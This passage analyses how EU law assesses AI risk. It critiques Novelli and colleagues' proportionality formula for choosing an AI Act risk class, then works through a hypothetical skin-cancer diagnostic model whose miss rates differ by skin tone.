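In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose a method for such choices based on the legal theorist Robert Alexy's proportionality test, which resembles the test EU courts apply when rights conflict. They wrote the method for a draft of the AI Act, to help decide which of the Act's four risk classes fits a system in a particular situation.

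The assessor first describes a concrete scenario using four factors borrowed from research on climate risk: the sources of harm, the people and values exposed, what makes them vulnerable, and the existing safeguards. These factors can interact to increase the risk. For example, biased data does more harm in an opaque system, because nobody can find and correct the bias, and even more where people already face discrimination.

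The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity, and reads a provisional class from a risk matrix. This class has to pass three tests:

1. Suitability: the duties or ban that come with the class must actually protect the value at risk.
2. Necessity: no other measure protects that value as well while interfering less with the value the system serves.
3. Proportionality in the narrow sense: the protection must be important enough to justify the interference.

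For the third test, Novelli and colleagues use a formula:

Q = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I is how much the class interferes with the value the system serves, and C is how important it is, in this scenario, to protect the competing value. W₁ and W₂ are the general weights of the two values. I is 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk duties, 2 for limited duties and 1 for minimal duties. C uses the same four numbers, from 16 for major importance to 1 for light importance. The measures are acceptable if the result is between 1 and 4, too lenient if it is below 1, and too strict if it is above 4.

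Novelli and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The system may be opaque and trained on outdated data, defendants may be poor or belong to a minority, and judges may not understand its limits. They assume that this scenario leads to a ban. The software serves public safety, which has a weight of 4. The competing principle, that punishment should depend on personal guilt, also has a weight of 4, and its importance in this case is 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban is just proportionate. If the importance were 2, the result would be 8 and the class would need revising.

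However, the example doesn't establish that a ban is the right answer, because imposing high-risk duties instead would give (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, which is also acceptable. The formula rules out some extreme choices but doesn't determine whether courts may use the software, which is probably what defendants most want to know.

The result also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The scale doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 and then jumps to 16. If a ban counted as 8, it would remain proportionate even with an importance of 2. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix compulsory numbers for fundamental rights in advance, and that attempts to rank the EU's rights have failed. They suggest that assessors can compare the values without numbers, and would have the Commission set the general weights and national authorities assess particular cases.

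Stating the weights answers part of Kaminski's criticism, because critics can then dispute them. The method also takes into account who is vulnerable, which an average over the whole population leaves out. Because it includes the burden of regulation, it can handle cases where refusing to use a system also does harm.

But the formula still allows a right to be traded off against other values. Even a right with the maximum weight of 16 can be outweighed if an assessor considers its protection only moderately important in the case. Against another value with the same weight, a ban scores (16 × 16) / (2 × 16) = 8, so it is disproportionate. Novelli and colleagues leave the protection of a right's essential core to the EU's Court of Justice, outside the formula. The formula also does not account for how many people gain or lose, or who they are.

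### A diagnostic model and two groups of patients

Suppose 10,000 people with skin cancer visit a group of hospitals each year, 9,000 with lighter skin and 1,000 with darker skin. Doctors miss 20 percent of the cancers in both groups. A developer offers a basic model that reads photographs and misses fewer cancers than doctors do in both groups, but the improvement is much larger for patients with lighter skin. The developer can also supply two variants, one adjusted to detect cancer at the same rate in both groups and one tuned to miss the fewest cancers overall. All three models produce the same number of false alarms.

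| Who reads the photographs | Missed, lighter skin | Missed, darker skin | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1,800 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 2,000 |
| Basic model | 900 (10%) | 180 (18%) | 1,080 |
| Equalised model | 1,170 (13%) | 130 (13%) | 1,300 |
| Tuned model | 720 (8%) | 220 (22%) | 940 |

A benefit-risk determination favours the basic model over the doctors because the model misses 920 fewer cancers and both groups of patients benefit. The tuned model looks even better if the hospitals count only the total, but it fails if they count by group, because it misses 20 more cancers than the doctors do among patients with darker skin. The regulation's phrase "benefits to the patient" doesn't settle whether "the patient" means an average patient or a member of each group.

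Article 9's baseline is what the developer could achieve, so improving on the doctors isn't enough. The basic model leaves two hazards, missed cancers and unequal detection. The equalised model removes the second but makes the first worse. Compared with the basic model, it finds 50 more cancers in patients with darker skin and 270 fewer in patients with lighter skin, so it misses 5.4 more in the second group for each additional one it finds in the first. Each model is better on one hazard, so the duty to reduce risk doesn't determine which to choose, and the developer has to decide what is acceptable. The basic model has a detection gap of 8 percentage points between the groups, so it passes if the developer permits a gap of 10 but fails if the limit is 5.

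The choice would be easier if the developer could improve the basic model without making anyone worse off. Suppose more training photographs of darker skin would lower the miss rate in that group to 12 percent and leave the other group's rate at 10 percent, reducing total misses to 1,020. Article 9 would then require the extra training because it is technically feasible, and the rules for medical devices would require it because it reduces risk without any loss of benefit.

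The third position depends on which right the patients have. If no group may lose out so that others gain, the basic and equalised models are both permissible and the tuned one isn't, even though it finds 140 more cancers than the basic model. A benefit-risk determination for each group gives the same result. If patients have a right to equal detection, only the equalised model is permissible.

| Test | Basic | Equalised | Tuned |
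|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cancers missed in total than by doctors | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fewer cancers missed in each group than by doctors | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gap of at most 5 points between groups | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Equal detection | Fail | Pass | Fail |

If the equalised model isn't available, a strict right to equal detection would require the hospitals to reject the basic model and keep relying on their doctors, who miss 20 more cancers than the model does in the group the right is supposed to protect. EU discrimination law is usually more flexible. It can allow a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if the practice serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If the equalised model were available, it would be harder to argue that the basic model's gap is necessary, but the 220 additional cancers that the equalised model misses would count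 in the basic model's favour.

The method of Novelli and colleagues can help decide how strictly to regulate this software, but not which version to buy. Suppose health and equality both have a weight of 4, and the importance of protecting equality is moderate, with a score of 2. A ban then scores 8 and is too strict, while high-risk duties score 2 and are acceptable. If an assessor learns that the tuned model makes one group worse off, they could raise the importance of protecting equality to 4, which would make a ban acceptable too. The distribution of harm affects the result only if the assessor chooses to reflect it in that score.

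Counting by group can hide harm too. Among the patients with darker skin, the basic model might find 100 cancers that the doctors would have missed, and miss 80 that the doctors would have found. Missed cancers in the group then fall from 200 to 180, as in the table, but the switch leaves 80 people worse off. None of the tests in the table would detect this. The hospitals could avoid it by having both a doctor and the model read every photograph and following up anything either finds. That would cut missed cancers in this group to 100, but more healthy patients would have biopsies.
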